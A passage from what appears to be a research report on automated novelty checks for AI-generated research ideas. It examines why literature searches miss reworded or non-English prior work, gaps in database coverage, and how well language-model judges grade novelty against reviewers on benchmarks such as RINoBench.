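The search caused most of the errors for both models. Out of every 100 reworded copies of prior work, Claude's search missed the source of about 42, and Claude failed to recognise the source in about six more cases where the search had found it. GPT-4o's search missed about 23, and GPT-4o failed to recognise the source in about eight more.

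This calculation assumes that a judge recognises a source among search results as reliably as when the researchers supply it alone, and that a judge never reports copying when the source is absent. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true. If the judge recognised only 80% of the sources that appeared among other papers, the searches would have found 64% and 86% of the sources. If instead the judge flagged 10% of the disguises because of some other paper, the figures would be 52% and 74%. In all of these cases, failed searches still account for close to half of the misses or more, and usually for most of them.

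GPT-4o may have done better partly because it reworded the prior work itself, which may make it better at guessing the originals. All 480 proposals were copies, so the test does not measure how often a check wrongly rejects novel ideas.

### Why the search misses the source

A model asked to search for prior work on the Semantic Resonance proposal would probably try queries such as "semantic resonance uncertainty language model" or "resonance graph reasoning paths". Some of these words are specific to the proposal and don't occur in the source. Others, like "uncertainty" and "language model", occur in the source but also in thousands of other papers.

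Keyword search handles this combination badly. If *n* out of *N* papers contain a word, BM25 gives it the weight

ln(1 + (*N* − *n* + 0.5) / (*n* + 0.5))

Suppose a database has a million papers, of which 50,000 contain "uncertainty" and 1,000 contain "resonance". The words' weights are then about 3.0 and 6.9. A paper on magnetic resonance imaging that matches only "resonance" can outscore a paper on uncertainty in language models that matches only "uncertainty". Giving rare words more weight helps find an idea's source when the two share their rare words, but makes the source harder to find when the idea's rare words are newly coined.

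Writing more queries doesn't necessarily help. Queries written from the same description tend to repeat its vocabulary, so if one misses the source, the others probably will too. A model could avoid this by first restating the method without its special names, for instance as "estimate uncertainty from the similarity between several sampled answers". But to do that, it must identify "resonance" as similarity, even though the idea's author, often the same model, has presented resonance as something new.

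Embedding search depends less on exact words, but it can still miss the source in a large database. Suppose the source is closer to the idea than 99.9% of all papers are. In a pool of 3,533 papers, like the one in *Harnessing Large Language Models for Scientific Novelty Detection*, only three or four papers would be closer, so the source would make the top ten. In Semantic Scholar, which has more than 200 million papers, about 200,000 would be closer. High recall in a small pool is therefore weak evidence that an open search would find the source. This limitation also applies to the rewording test by Liu and colleagues, in which each disguised paper's source was one of at most 20 papers.

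A document with a score of 4 may take its method from two or three papers, none of which contains all of it. Si and colleagues' filter looks for a single paper with the same problem and approach, so even if the search found all of those papers, the filter could compare the idea with each one and still pass it.

### Does newer search close the gap?

Both models in the copying test date from 2024. A newer model may recognize *Generating with Confidence* from its training despite the renaming, but it still needs the search to find papers it didn't learn about in training.

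The *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* reports the closest recent measurement. The organisers had language models merge two to four papers into a new one, and six teams tried to find the sources among 100,000 papers. The best system placed 85% of the sources in its top ten results and 96% in its top 100. BM25 alone placed 58% in the top ten, and a plain embedding search placed 45%.

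The winning team split each document into sentences and used every sentence as a separate query, for both keyword and embedding search. Single sentences worked better than longer passages or the whole document, which makes sense because a sentence about a borrowed step can match its source even when the rest of the document is about something else. Reranking was less reliable. When another team let a second model reorder its results completely, the share of sources in the top ten fell from 65% to 57%, but it rose to 67% when the team blended the old and new scores instead.

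A novelty check would probably do worse than these results. The queries were whole papers, which contain many technical phrases that survive paraphrasing, while an idea may be only a few sentences long. The organisers also picked the 200 documents from 898 usable ones, favouring those with recoverable traces of their sources. On another 543 documents that weren't selected this way, the best system tested found 80% of the sources in its top ten and BM25 found 55%, but the winning team's system wasn't tested on them.

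Three other benchmarks test "agentic" search, in which a model reads its results and decides what to look for next. They measure how many of a set of relevant papers the model finds, which is in some ways harder than finding a single reworded paper. None of them measures how often a model does the latter.

- *ScholarQuest* (2026) uses complex requests for papers. Agents had 27% to 31% of the relevant papers in their top 100 results, compared with 21% for a single embedding search or a combination of embeddings and keywords.
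- *TaxoBench* (2026) asks agents to find the papers that experts cited in surveys of a topic. The best of seven "deep research" agents, which search at length and write a report, found 21%. In a later test of three newer agents, the best found 25%, but the newer agents gained mainly by listing more papers, including more irrelevant ones.
- *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) asks for papers that could inspire a given piece of research. About half of the right papers didn't appear in any search during an agent's run.

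*ScholarCatalyst* also found that agents discard good results. Two kinds of agent kept only 57% and 48% of the right papers that a standard search had placed in its top 100. In one case, the standard search ranked two of the right papers first and fifth, and both agents found them in their first search. One agent then left one of them out of its final list, and the other left out both. One of the agents' follow-up searches found a paper that the standard search had ranked below 100th, but others focused on a subtopic and missed relevant work.

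In *ScholarQuest*, repeated searching found 25–50% more papers than the best single search. But a check that relies on it can still miss a large share of the relevant literature, and none of these studies has shown that it reliably finds a known idea under a new name. A direct test would repeat the 480-paper experiment with current agents searching an open database, and record separately whether the source appeared in the results and whether the judge recognised it.

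### How many old ideas remain among those that pass

A user who sees only the ideas that passed needs to know how many of those are old. This depends on the catch rate *c*, the false-rejection rate *f* and the share *π* of ideas that were old to begin with:

share old among passes = *π*(1 − *c*) / [*π*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *π*)(1 − *f*)]

This example uses the catch rates from the copying test, but the other numbers are invented. Suppose a system generates 1,000 ideas, of which 300 are old, and the check wrongly rejects 10% of the 700 new ones. The check then passes 630 new ideas whichever detector it uses.

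| Detector | Old ideas caught | Old ideas passed | Old ideas among passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 154 | 146 | 19% |
| GPT-4o with search | 206 | 94 | 13% |
| Judge always given the source | 267 | 33 | 5% |

With Claude, 19% of the ideas that pass the check still repeat earlier work, compared with 30% of ideas before the check. If the search always found the earlier work, this would fall to 5% without any improvement in the judge.

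The share of old ideas among those that pass depends as much on how many were old to begin with as on the detector. If 600 of the 1,000 ideas were old, 45% of those that passed with Claude would be old, and 34% with GPT-4o. So when a generator mostly restates published work, many of the ideas that pass can be old even if the check catches more than half of the old ones.

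## What do the checks miss in other languages and in unpublished work?

A search can miss an English paper in its database when the idea has been reworded. A paper in another language is harder to find, and no search can return work that nobody has written up. The checks described so far use English prompts, so their queries will normally be in English too. There doesn't appear to be a published test of any novelty check on prior work in other languages. Liu and colleagues, for example, took their test papers from machine-learning conferences that publish in English. The size of the problem therefore has to be estimated from research on non-English literature, databases, and cross-language search.

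### What exists only in other languages

The most thorough count of non-English studies comes from conservation science. In *Tapping into non-English-language science for the conservation of global biodiversity*, Amano, Berdejo-Espinola and colleagues (2021) screened 419,679 papers from 326 journals in 16 languages other than English and found 1,234 studies that tested whether a conservation measure works. An existing database that uses the same criteria held 4,412 studies in English, so about 22% of the combined total was in other languages.

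The non-English studies often covered different places and species from the English ones. Amano and colleagues divided the map into a grid of two-degree by two-degree cells. Non-English studies came from 353 cells, 238 of which had no English study. The non-English studies also covered 217 bird, 64 mammal and 9 amphibian species that the English studies didn't.

Other evidence suggests that this literature is large and growing. According to *Growth of non‐English‐language literature on biodiversity conservation*, nearly 36% of the conservation articles published in 2014 were not in English, and most information on Japan's endemic and threatened bats is available only in Japanese. Amano and colleagues found that the yearly number of relevant studies per journal rose in six of the twelve languages with enough data and fell significantly in none.

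The 22% isn't the share of conservation ideas that exist only in other languages, because a Japanese study may test a measure that English papers had already tested on another species. Whether those English papers make the idea old for the Japanese species depends on the definition of novelty. Conservation is also unusually local. I expect a much lower share in machine learning, where researchers worldwide publish in the same few English-language conferences.

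Amano and colleagues also found that studies in ten of the 16 languages tended to have weaker designs than English ones, for example by lacking a control group. These weaknesses matter much less for a novelty check than for deciding whether a measure works, because even a badly controlled trial shows that somebody has already tried the idea.

### How much of it the databases hold

The databases differ greatly in how much non-English work they include. The table's figures for OpenAlex and Web of Science come from *Evaluating the Linguistic Coverage of OpenAlex* (Céspedes, Kozlowski and colleagues, 2024), those for Scopus and Dimensions from *Large-scale comparison of bibliographic data sources* (2020), and the one for Google Scholar from *Google Scholar as a data source for research assessment* (2018).

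| Database | Share of documents in English |
|---|---|
| Web of Science | 96% |
| Scopus | 90% |
| Dimensions | 86% |
| OpenAlex, by its own labels | 75% |
| OpenAlex, after people checked a sample | about 68% |
| Google Scholar | about 50% |

Google Scholar has the broadest mix of languages but is the least useful to an automated check because it has no API, according to *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (Kinney, Anastasiades and colleagues, 2023). That paper describes Semantic Scholar, the database that most novelty checks use, but doesn't break down its contents by language. Nobody else seems to have published a breakdown either.

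Comparing databases gives a better idea of how much each one misses than looking at its mix of languages. The 2020 comparison found a match in Dimensions or Microsoft Academic for only about 40% of the non-English documents in Scopus, and a match in Scopus for only 19% of those in Dimensions. Microsoft Academic has since closed, but OpenAlex inherited most of its data. A check that queries a single database could therefore miss much of the non-English work that another one holds.

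Coverage can also collapse without warning. Zheng, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex*, examined papers from China that OpenAlex labelled as English. From 2003 to 2011, about 60–70% of them came from CNKI, China's largest bibliographic database. By 2016 the share had fallen to 1.6%. Zheng and colleagues suspect that CNKI restricted access from abroad, but they couldn't confirm it. Even in the earlier years, OpenAlex included only a small and erratic share of the CNKI articles from China's two leading universities. A check that searches OpenAlex is therefore much less likely to find a Chinese journal article from 2018 than one from 2008, although the newer article is probably closer to what an AI system would propose today.

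### Wrong language labels

Zheng and colleagues opened 736 of the CNKI papers labeled as English and found that 700 were in Chinese. Céspedes and colleagues checked articles in many languages by hand and estimate that 14.7% of OpenAlex's language labels are wrong. They estimate that about 5.5 million articles in Chinese and about 4 million in Russian are labeled as English.

The errors arise because OpenAlex's software guesses a paper's language from the abstract, or from the title if there is no abstract, and many non-English journals print English versions of both. *Investigating Document Type, Language, Publication Year, and Author Count Discrepancies* (2025) compared the records of about six million papers that are in both Web of Science and OpenAlex. Chinese was the fifth most common language by Web of Science's labels, but OpenAlex labelled only 394 of the papers as Chinese.

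For a novelty check, this mistake is mostly harmless. A Chinese paper usually gets an English label because its record has an English abstract, which an English query can match. The mistake matters if a developer tries to extend a check by filtering OpenAlex for papers in Chinese, because the filter would leave out millions of them.

### Searching in one language for papers in another

When a paper's record has no English abstract, the search has to match an English query with text in another language. Keyword search mostly fails at this unless software first translates the query or the papers. Multilingual embeddings can work without translation because they match text by meaning across languages.

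The best embedding models have shown encouraging results in cross-language search. In *CLIRudit*, Valentini, Kozlowski and Larivière (2025) searched 16,389 French abstracts, mostly in the humanities and social sciences, using English keywords chosen by the papers' authors. Searching the French text with large embedding models worked about as well as searching with human translations. BM25 was also competitive after a language model translated the abstracts into English.

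Chinese is a harder case because it shares almost no vocabulary with English. *NeuCLIRTech* (Lawrie, Mayfield and colleagues, 2026) tested searches of nearly 400,000 Chinese scientific abstracts using nDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that gives more credit for relevant papers near the top of the list. *ChemCLIR-Bench* (Astaraki, Khodadad and colleagues, 2026) tested searches of chemical patents in five languages and measured how often the right patent was among the top ten results. The two measures aren't comparable, but each row of the table shows how much one system's score fell when the query and the document were in different languages.

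| Search | Measure | Same language | Different languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese abstracts, best embedding (Qwen3-8B) | nDCG | 0.480 | 0.472 |
| Chinese abstracts, worst system across languages | nDCG | 0.307 | 0.044 |
| Patents, best embedding (embeddinggemma) | Recall in top ten | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Patents, e5-large-instruct | Recall in top ten | 0.73 | 0.09 |

The last row shows that a test with queries and patents in the same language could mislead developers. In such a test, e5-large-instruct looks almost as good as the best model, but it hardly works at all across languages.

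The best model probably lost so much more on patents than on Chinese abstracts for two reasons. All the models in the patent test were small, with under a billion parameters, while Qwen3-8B has about eight billion. The patent collection also mixed languages, so a German patent was ranked against English ones on the same subject. For English queries, embeddinggemma placed the English version of a patent in its top ten 69% of the time and the German version only 18%. Real scholarly databases also mix languages, so the patent test probably better predicts how a novelty check would do with a small embedding model.

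Reading further down the list of results helps, but most of the checks in this report compare an idea with ten to twenty papers, which is usually too few. A user of embeddinggemma would have to read 36 results to find a version in the query's own language for 80% of the patent queries, and 121 to find a version in another language.

Translation can also get technical terms wrong. Lawrie and colleagues cite a Chinese chemistry title containing the word "racemic", which describes an equal mixture of two mirror-image molecules. In 2023 Google Translate rendered the word as "external anti-rotation", a phrase no chemist would search for. Current language models translate much better, and a check could use them to translate each query into several major languages for very little money.

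### Following one paper through a check

Suppose a regional engineering journal in Brazil has published an article in Portuguese that describes exactly the invented river idea of reading flood levels off bridge pillars in traffic-camera pictures. A check can miss this article at several points.

1. **Indexing.** The database may not include the journal, and then no query can find the article.
2. **The record.** The database may have the title but no English abstract, or no abstract at all. Semantic Scholar, according to Kinney and colleagues, distributes abstracts only where licences allow it.
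3. **The query.** "Flood level traffic camera" has no words in common with a Portuguese title, so a keyword search gives the article a score of zero.
4. **The embedding.** A weak multilingual embedding may rank hundreds of English papers about floods above it.
5. **The shortlist.** Even with a good embedding, the article must reach the top ten or so to be compared with the idea.
6. **The judge.** Current language models read Portuguese well, so this is probably the smallest risk, unless the abstract doesn't mention the pillars.

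Some invented numbers show how the losses add up. Suppose the database holds 60% of such articles, and 70% of those have an English abstract. The search finds an article with an English abstract 70% of the time and one without it 20% of the time. The judge recognises 90% of the articles it receives. The catch rate is then

0.6 × (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2) × 0.9 ≈ 0.30

With the same judge and a search that finds 70% of indexed English papers, the catch rate for ideas in those papers is 0.63. If a better embedding let the search find 70% of indexed Portuguese articles too, the catch rate for ideas in Portuguese articles would rise from 0.30 to 0.38. In this example, adding all the missing Portuguese articles to the database without improving the search would help more, raising the rate from 0.30 to 0.50.

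The effect on the overall catch rate depends on the share of old ideas that exist only in other languages. If that share is 5%, the catch rate falls slightly, from 0.63 to 0.61. If it is 30%, the catch rate falls to 0.53.

Researchers could adapt the experiment by Liu and colleagues to replace these guesses with measurements. They would put the original paper in the pool in Portuguese or Chinese, with and without an English abstract, and count how often each check still rejected the English proposal based on it.

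### Details outside the abstract

Even when a paper is in English, the database may hold only its abstract. *OARelatedWork* (2024) built a collection of papers from Semantic Scholar's data and reports that about 90% had only an abstract. The share with full text varies by field. Dividing Kinney and colleagues' count of full-text papers by their count of all records gives about 16% in mathematics, 8% in computer science, 4% in engineering and 1% in history. *S2ORC* (2019) reports that the full-text collection was limited to English at its release.

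A check that reads only abstracts will miss any idea that appears only in the rest of the paper. The controlled tests don't measure these misses, because Liu and colleagues gave every check only titles and abstracts, and Schopf and Färber did the same in their benchmark.

Indirect evidence suggests that abstracts leave out much of what specialists know. In the study by Shahid and colleagues, experts drew on outside knowledge for at least 17 of the first 51 ideas they labelled. That knowledge may have come from the body of the retrieved papers, from papers the search missed, or from no paper at all.

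### Recent papers, theses, patents and products

New papers take time to reach a database. Kinney and colleagues report that Semantic Scholar has more than 50 sources and that most of them update daily, so a check that queries the live service may be only slightly behind, although there doesn't seem to be a published measurement of the full delay. But the downloadable copies are monthly. If a topic gets 60 new papers a month and a developer always uses the latest copy, the check will miss about 30 papers on average.

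Coverage of theses is uneven. OpenAlex includes them and collects records from university repositories, but a thesis that exists only on a department's website or a library shelf may have no record anywhere.

Patents are easier to search but are usually in separate databases. Astaraki and colleagues built their test from public Google Patents and European Patent Office data, so access isn't the obstacle. Yet among the checks compared earlier, none of those that search a fixed set of databases includes a patent database. This gap probably matters most in fields such as chemistry and engineering, where a company may patent a method without publishing a paper on it.

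Other ideas exist only as software or products. A web search can find some of these, but the prompt can exclude them. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) uses a model that searches the web to judge novelty, with instructions not to use blogs, news articles or commercial pages as evidence of prior academic work. This sensibly guards against unreliable sources, but if a company already sold flood monitoring by traffic camera and had published nothing about it, the model would probably judge the river idea to be new.

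Failed experiments are even harder to find, because researchers often don't write them up. An obvious idea that ten laboratories have tried and abandoned can leave no trace in the literature, so a novelty check would pass it, while an equally obvious idea that worked would have several papers and fail. As a result, the ideas from an AI scientist that pass the check will include a disproportionate number of known dead ends.

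### Co-Scientist and the bacterial gene-transfer hypothesis

In 2025 the microbiologists José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London, working with Google, described a test of Co-Scientist on a question whose answer they had found in the laboratory but not yet published. The question was how the same cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria with the help of phages, get into quite different species. Phages are viruses that infect bacteria, and most can infect only a narrow range of them. A phage has a shell, or capsid, that carries its DNA and a tail that attaches to the bacterium.

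Their unpublished experiments showed that cf-PICIs make their own capsids and combine them with tails from different phages. The tail determines which bacteria the particle can enter, so using a variety of tails lets the DNA reach new species. Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis was essentially this explanation.

Part of the answer was already in print, though. In 2023 Penadés's group published a paper whose title states that these elements steal phage tails to spread. The material the researchers gave Co-Scientist included that paper and a short document with background and the question. The system added the step from taking tails to taking them from phages of other species, which is useful but much smaller than the whole mechanism.

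A novelty check run at the time should have found the 2023 paper. Whether it should have rejected the hypothesis depends on how novelty is defined. The hypothesis might score a 2 or a 3 on Schopf and Färber's scale, since it extends a known mechanism to explain something new. A filter that looks for the same problem and the same approach in one paper would probably have passed the hypothesis, because the 2023 paper didn't explain the spread between species.

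But the laboratory's own unpublished results already contained the complete idea. If prior work includes unpublished work, the hypothesis was not new, and even a perfect search of every database would have missed the overlap. We know about the overlap only because the laboratory that asked the question already had the answer. If another laboratory had asked it, Co-Scientist's hypothesis would have looked entirely new.

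### What better coverage could fix

Much of the missing work is within reach of a better search, as the table shows.

| Where the idea already exists | What could find it |
|---|---|
| A journal that the database doesn't include | Searching more databases, including national ones |
| An indexed paper with no English abstract | Translated queries or a strong multilingual embedding |
| The body of a paper | Full-text search, with the relevant passage shown to the judge |
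| A patent, a code library or a product | Searches of patents, code and the wider web |
| A paper posted last week | A live search, repeated just before the experiments start |
| A manuscript in preparation, an internal company report or an abandoned experiment | No literature search, though a specialist may know of it |

A developer who adds patents and five more languages to the search may have to make the judge stricter about what counts as the same idea, because extra candidates also raise the risk of false matches.

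### How researchers limit their claims

Some recent systems write these limits into their instructions. *TIGER* (2026), which generates ideas to suit a particular researcher's taste, gives its judge a literature review and asks it to rate novelty "relative to the supplied review, not global novelty". On the judge's scale of 0 to 4, a 2 can mean either a modest advance or serious uncertainty about whether there is one. The instructions also state that a lack of evidence "does not certify either novelty or duplication".

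The web-searching judge in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* reports the strength of its evidence in a separate field. If it finds no sufficiently relevant academic work, it must mark the coverage as low and explain the limitation. This is much more informative than CoI-Agent's rule of passing an idea after an empty search, because readers can tell whether an idea passed a comparison with close papers or the judge found nothing to compare it with.

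In *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale*, Jansen, Clark and colleagues (2026) describe a system that reads up to 100 papers on a question and proposes general laws. They count a law as novel if it offers an insight that prior work doesn't explicitly state. They call their automated measures of novelty and other qualities approximate. The system can read only papers with an open-access copy, so any novelty estimate based on what it reads is also approximate.

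Their results also show that a search often finds nothing for unusual ideas. Jansen and colleagues searched six months of later papers for experiments that tested each law. They found some evidence for 51% of the laws when they had asked the system for accurate ones based on the literature, but for only 16% when they had asked for novel ones. Some of the other 84% of the novel laws may be new, but others may be too vague to test or may use terms that the search didn't match.

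Schopf and Färber deal with poor coverage by removing the affected ideas from their benchmark. Each idea comes from a conference submission, and they drop it if they can retrieve fewer than five of the papers that the submission cites, usually because Semantic Scholar doesn't have the rest. They also drop it if the reviewers' reasons refer to work that isn't in the retrieved abstracts. This makes the remaining labels easier to verify, but it leaves out the ideas whose prior work is hardest to find. A model is therefore likely to do better on the benchmark than on topics that the database covers badly.

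## Once the right papers are found, does the model judge them correctly?

Given the right papers, language models are fairly good at recognizing that an idea isn't new when one paper contains all of it. They are much less reliable at deciding how novel an idea is when earlier papers contain only parts of it.

### Recognising a duplicate and grading novelty

Suppose a model is given the invented river idea and "Stage estimation from roadside video using piers" and must decide whether the two are substantially the same. They differ only in vocabulary, so a model that recognizes this should answer yes.

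Now suppose no paper contains the whole idea. In one paper, a purpose-built camera reads river levels from a painted gauge, and in another, traffic cameras spot flooded roads. On Schopf and Färber's five-point scale, the river idea could be a 2 (a minor variation of the gauge paper), a 3 (a new combination of known parts) or perhaps a 4. A model can describe both papers correctly and still score the idea differently from a reviewer, because it also has to decide how much the differences matter.

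On the duplicate task, judges shown a copied source caught the copying roughly 89% of the time. A low score on grading novelty doesn't contradict that result, because it measures a different task.

### How RINoBench tests grading

The main test of grading is RINoBench, which Schopf and Färber built from 6,410 papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023. Reviewers had scored each paper's technical and empirical "novelty and significance". Schopf and Färber dropped every paper for which any two of these scores differed by more than a point, leaving 3,535, and further quality checks reduced the set to 1,381. They averaged each paper's scores and grouped the averages into a five-point scale. A language model then rewrote each paper as an idea with a problem statement, an objective and a proposed approach.

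The judge receives the idea, the definitions of the five scores, and the titles and abstracts of about 25 papers that the original submission cited. It doesn't search for papers itself. It returns a score and a short justification.

Schopf and Färber tested seven models on 277 of the ideas. Their main measure is F1, which for any one score is

F1 = 2 × (ideas given that score by both model and reviewers) / (ideas given it by the model + ideas given it by reviewers)

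Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 values for the five scores, so rare scores count as much as common ones. The table also shows the average error, which is the average number of points between the model's score and the reviewers'. The last three rows can be calculated from the number of test ideas with each score.

| Judge | Macro-F1 | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.2% | 0.93 |
| o3 | 16.2% | 0.93 |
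| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.6% | 0.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.6% | 1.00 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 13.0% | 1.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.3% | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 9.5% | 1.04 |
| Always answering 3 | 9.6% | 0.86 |
| Tossing a coin between 3 and 4 | 15.1% | 0.95 |
| Picking any score at random | 18.5% | 1.44 |

GPT-5 and o3 did only slightly better than a coin toss between 3 and 4, and the other five models did worse. The models mostly chose 3s and 4s, and none correctly gave a 1.

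Newer models had the same problem. *Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026) tested six more, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and their macro-F1 ranged from 15.1% to 17.1%. GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 3.0% for the score of 2, which almost certainly means that it gave six or seven ideas a 2 and was right about one. Rejecting every idea that GPT-5.4 scored at 2 or below would probably have caught no more than seven of the 75 ideas that reviewers scored that low.

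The labels may be part of the problem. The ICLR reviewers scored novelty and significance together, and Schopf and Färber added their five definitions afterwards. An idea in the lowest band is therefore labelled "all aspects already exist in prior work", even if its reviewers thought it was only a small, unimportant advance. A model that applies the definition literally may have good reason not to give such an idea a 1.

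### Similar reasons, different scores

Schopf and Färber mainly found that the models' reasons were much closer to the reviewers' than the models' scores were. They used GPT-4.1 to split each justification into points about what was already known and what was new. By this count, GPT-5's justifications covered about 90% of the reviewers' points about known work and 86% of their points about novelty. Fewer than 1% of GPT-5's points lacked support in the idea or the supplied papers.

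We would expect this if grading mostly means judging how much differences matter. Two people can agree that the river idea replaces a painted gauge with a bridge pillar but disagree about whether that is a minor variation or a new combination.

But the measure is generous. It counts how many of the model's points the reviewers' text supports and divides that by the number of points the reviewers made, capped at 100%. A model that makes the same point in two ways can get credit twice, and GPT-5's justifications were much longer than the reviewers'. The reviewers' text was also partly written by a language model, which merged their comments into one justification and could see the final score.

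Schopf and colleagues think the models encode a better judgement than the one they express. To test this, they trained a simple classifier to predict the reviewers' score from the model's hidden state (the numbers it computes internally) at the end of its reasoning. Macro-F1 rose to between 20% and 25% across nine open models, an average relative gain of 22% over the best alternative method for each model. This suggests that the hidden states contain some information that is missing from the written scores. However, the classifier was trained on about 1,100 labelled ideas, so it may also have learned how often ICLR reviewers give each score. Even 25% isn't far above the 18.5% that random answers get.

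### Judging research questions

Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, tested judges on research questions instead of whole ideas so that the quality of a proposed method couldn't affect the verdict. They used language models to reconstruct 1,434 questions addressed in 746 recent computer-science papers. Six models then read the earlier papers behind each question and wrote five questions of their own. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored all the questions from 0 to 3 on originality, non-obviousness and how well they addressed a gap in the literature.

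The rating format made a large difference. Both judges rated the best of GPT-5.5's five questions as less obvious than the authors' question in 27% of cases when they scored each question separately, and in 49% when they saw the questions side by side.

Two experts then compared the authors' question with one of GPT-5.5's in 50 cases, without knowing which was which. The table shows which question each evaluator considered less obvious.

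| Evaluator | Authors' question | GPT-5.5's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |

Sinhahajari and colleagues conclude that the judges favour generated questions, but the design exaggerates this preference. The judges' results compare the highest score among five generated questions with a single score for the authors' question. If all six were equally good and the scores varied at random without ties, a generated question would score highest in 5/6 (83%) of cases. Gemini's 82% could therefore mean that it couldn't tell the questions apart. Either way, the judges didn't share the experts' preference for the authors' questions.

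The experts weren't a very reliable standard either. They agreed with each other in 60% of cases, but they would have agreed in 49% by chance because both usually chose the authors' question, so Cohen's kappa was only about 0.21. An expert and a judge agreed in 22% to 40% of cases, with a kappa between 0.03 and 0.06.

The experts complained that many generated questions were narrow and too closely tied to one background paper. Cosine similarity didn't show this, since the authors' questions were on average slightly closer to the background papers. But when the researchers asked the two judges which question was less tied to its sources, the judges chose the authors' in 82% and 90% of cases. A judge may do better when asked about a specific property like this than about novelty in general. Narrowness doesn't explain the whole disagreement, though, because the experts still preferred the authors'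 questions in 62% and 56% of cases after a revised prompt got Gemini 3.1 Pro to write broader ones.

None of this shows that the generated questions were old, because a question can be new even if it is more obvious than the one behind a well-cited paper.

### How far human reviewers agree

Experts often disagree with each other when scoring ideas, so a model can't consistently match them. *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) examined expert scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, for 98 ideas from the study by Si and colleagues. Two experts gave the same score 20% of the time and came within one point 49% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure like kappa that can give credit for near misses, was about 0.25.

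The paper treats this as a practical ceiling and argues that its own method, whose scores had a correlation of 0.37 with the experts' average, comes close to it. That is too pessimistic about what a model could achieve, because averaging cancels some of the experts' disagreement. If one expert's score has a reliability of *r*, the average of *k* experts has a reliability of

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

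With *r* = 0.25 and three experts, the reliability of their average rating is 0.5. Even a perfect judge could expect a correlation with that average of at most the square root of 0.5, about 0.71. The best model in the comparison, GPT-5.2, reached 0.43. So models have some ability to rank ideas by novelty, but human disagreement doesn't account for all of their errors.

Written assessments show similar disagreement. In *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"*, Afzal, Nakov and colleagues (2025) studied 182 ICLR 2025 submissions and found that reviewers of the same paper agreed on its novelty 63% of the time. A system built on GPT-4.1 agreed with the reviewers' conclusions 75% of the time and with their reasoning 87%. These figures are probably too high, because GPT-4.1 also rewrote the reviewers' comments and judged the agreement, and the researchers had used the same papers to design the prompts.

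Reviewers' overall ratings of the same paper also vary widely. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.36 between two reviewers' scores at ICLR 2023. *Paper Quality Assessment based on Individual Wisdom Metrics from Open Peer Review* (2025) reports that this correlation was 0.24 among reviewers with little confidence in their scores and 0.49 among the most confident.

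### What removing disagreement does to a benchmark

The limit on disagreement in RINoBench removed 45% of the papers. The remaining labels are more reliable, but the benchmark lacks the contested ideas that a working novelty check would have to judge. Because the limit applied across technical and empirical novelty together, it also excluded papers that reviewers found technically original but empirically routine.

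Selecting papers on which reviewers agree can also produce labels that reflect more than novelty. From the same two years of ICLR, Liu and Zhai took the papers that reviewers agreed were highest or lowest in novelty. High novelty matched acceptance, and low novelty matched rejection, for 93.5% of papers when they were grouped by technical novelty and 97% when grouped by empirical novelty. A judge could therefore do well on these papers by recognising good work rather than novelty.

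One system seems to have done that. RAG-Novelty shows a language model the paper along with information about similar ones, and its scores correlated at 0.69 with the reviewers' technical novelty scores. When Liu and Zhai replaced that information with the information for a different paper, the correlation barely changed, at 0.68. Among accepted papers alone, the correlation was no longer distinguishable from zero. RINoBench includes middling papers and has a looser limit on disagreement, so the overlap with quality is probably weaker there.

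### Have the models already seen the papers?

The ICLR papers and reviews from 2022 and 2023 were public long before developers trained most of these models. Liu and Zhai tested whether two models recognised papers from a set of 344. GPT-5 mini predicted acceptance with an AUROC of 0.87 from the title and abstract, and 0.85 when these were thoroughly paraphrased. When asked about 150 papers, it named ICLR as the venue for only 1.3%. This suggests that it relied more on the content than on memory of the paper, though a model can learn how a paper was received without being able to name the venue.

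Memorised reviews would normally raise a model's score on RINoBench, so the low scores suggest that memorisation didn't help much. Knowledge of later papers could make a model's judgements worse, however, because a technique that was new in 2022 may look routine to a model trained on three more years of papers that use it.

Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, avoided this problem by using submissions to ICLR 2026, whose deadline fell after the training cutoffs of the six models in their main test. They kept only clear cases. Papers counted as novel if most reviewers praised their originality, none objected to it, and their ratings were in the top tenth of their area. The criteria for the other group were the reverse. The models' macro-F1 ranged from 61% to 81%, compared with about 50% for guessing between the two labels. Because the groups also differed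 in overall rating, the models may again have succeeded partly by recognising quality.

The results depended heavily on the prompt. Removing a warning not to credit trivial advances lowered Claude Opus 4.6's macro-F1 from 81% to 74% but raised GPT-5.4's from 67% to 77%. In another test, the models had to choose the more novel of two ideas, one from a highly rated paper and one from a language model. Deleting a sentence saying that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not changed GPT-5.4's verdict on 56% of the pairs.

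Supplying related papers helped some judges but not others. Adding five abstracts raised GPT-5.4's macro-F1 from 67% to 73% but left Claude Opus 4.6's at about 80%. Sternlicht and colleagues examined ten cases in which the abstracts had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In one, a judge first rated a combination of two concepts as novel, as the reviewers had, then rated it as not novel after reading a separate paper on each concept. In another, a judge correctly called an idea a broad combination of known parts, then rated it as novel when the supplied papers didn't contain that combination. Judging an idea claim by claim could make the first error more likely, because every claim can be old even if the combination is new.

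## Which checks catch old ideas without rejecting new ones?

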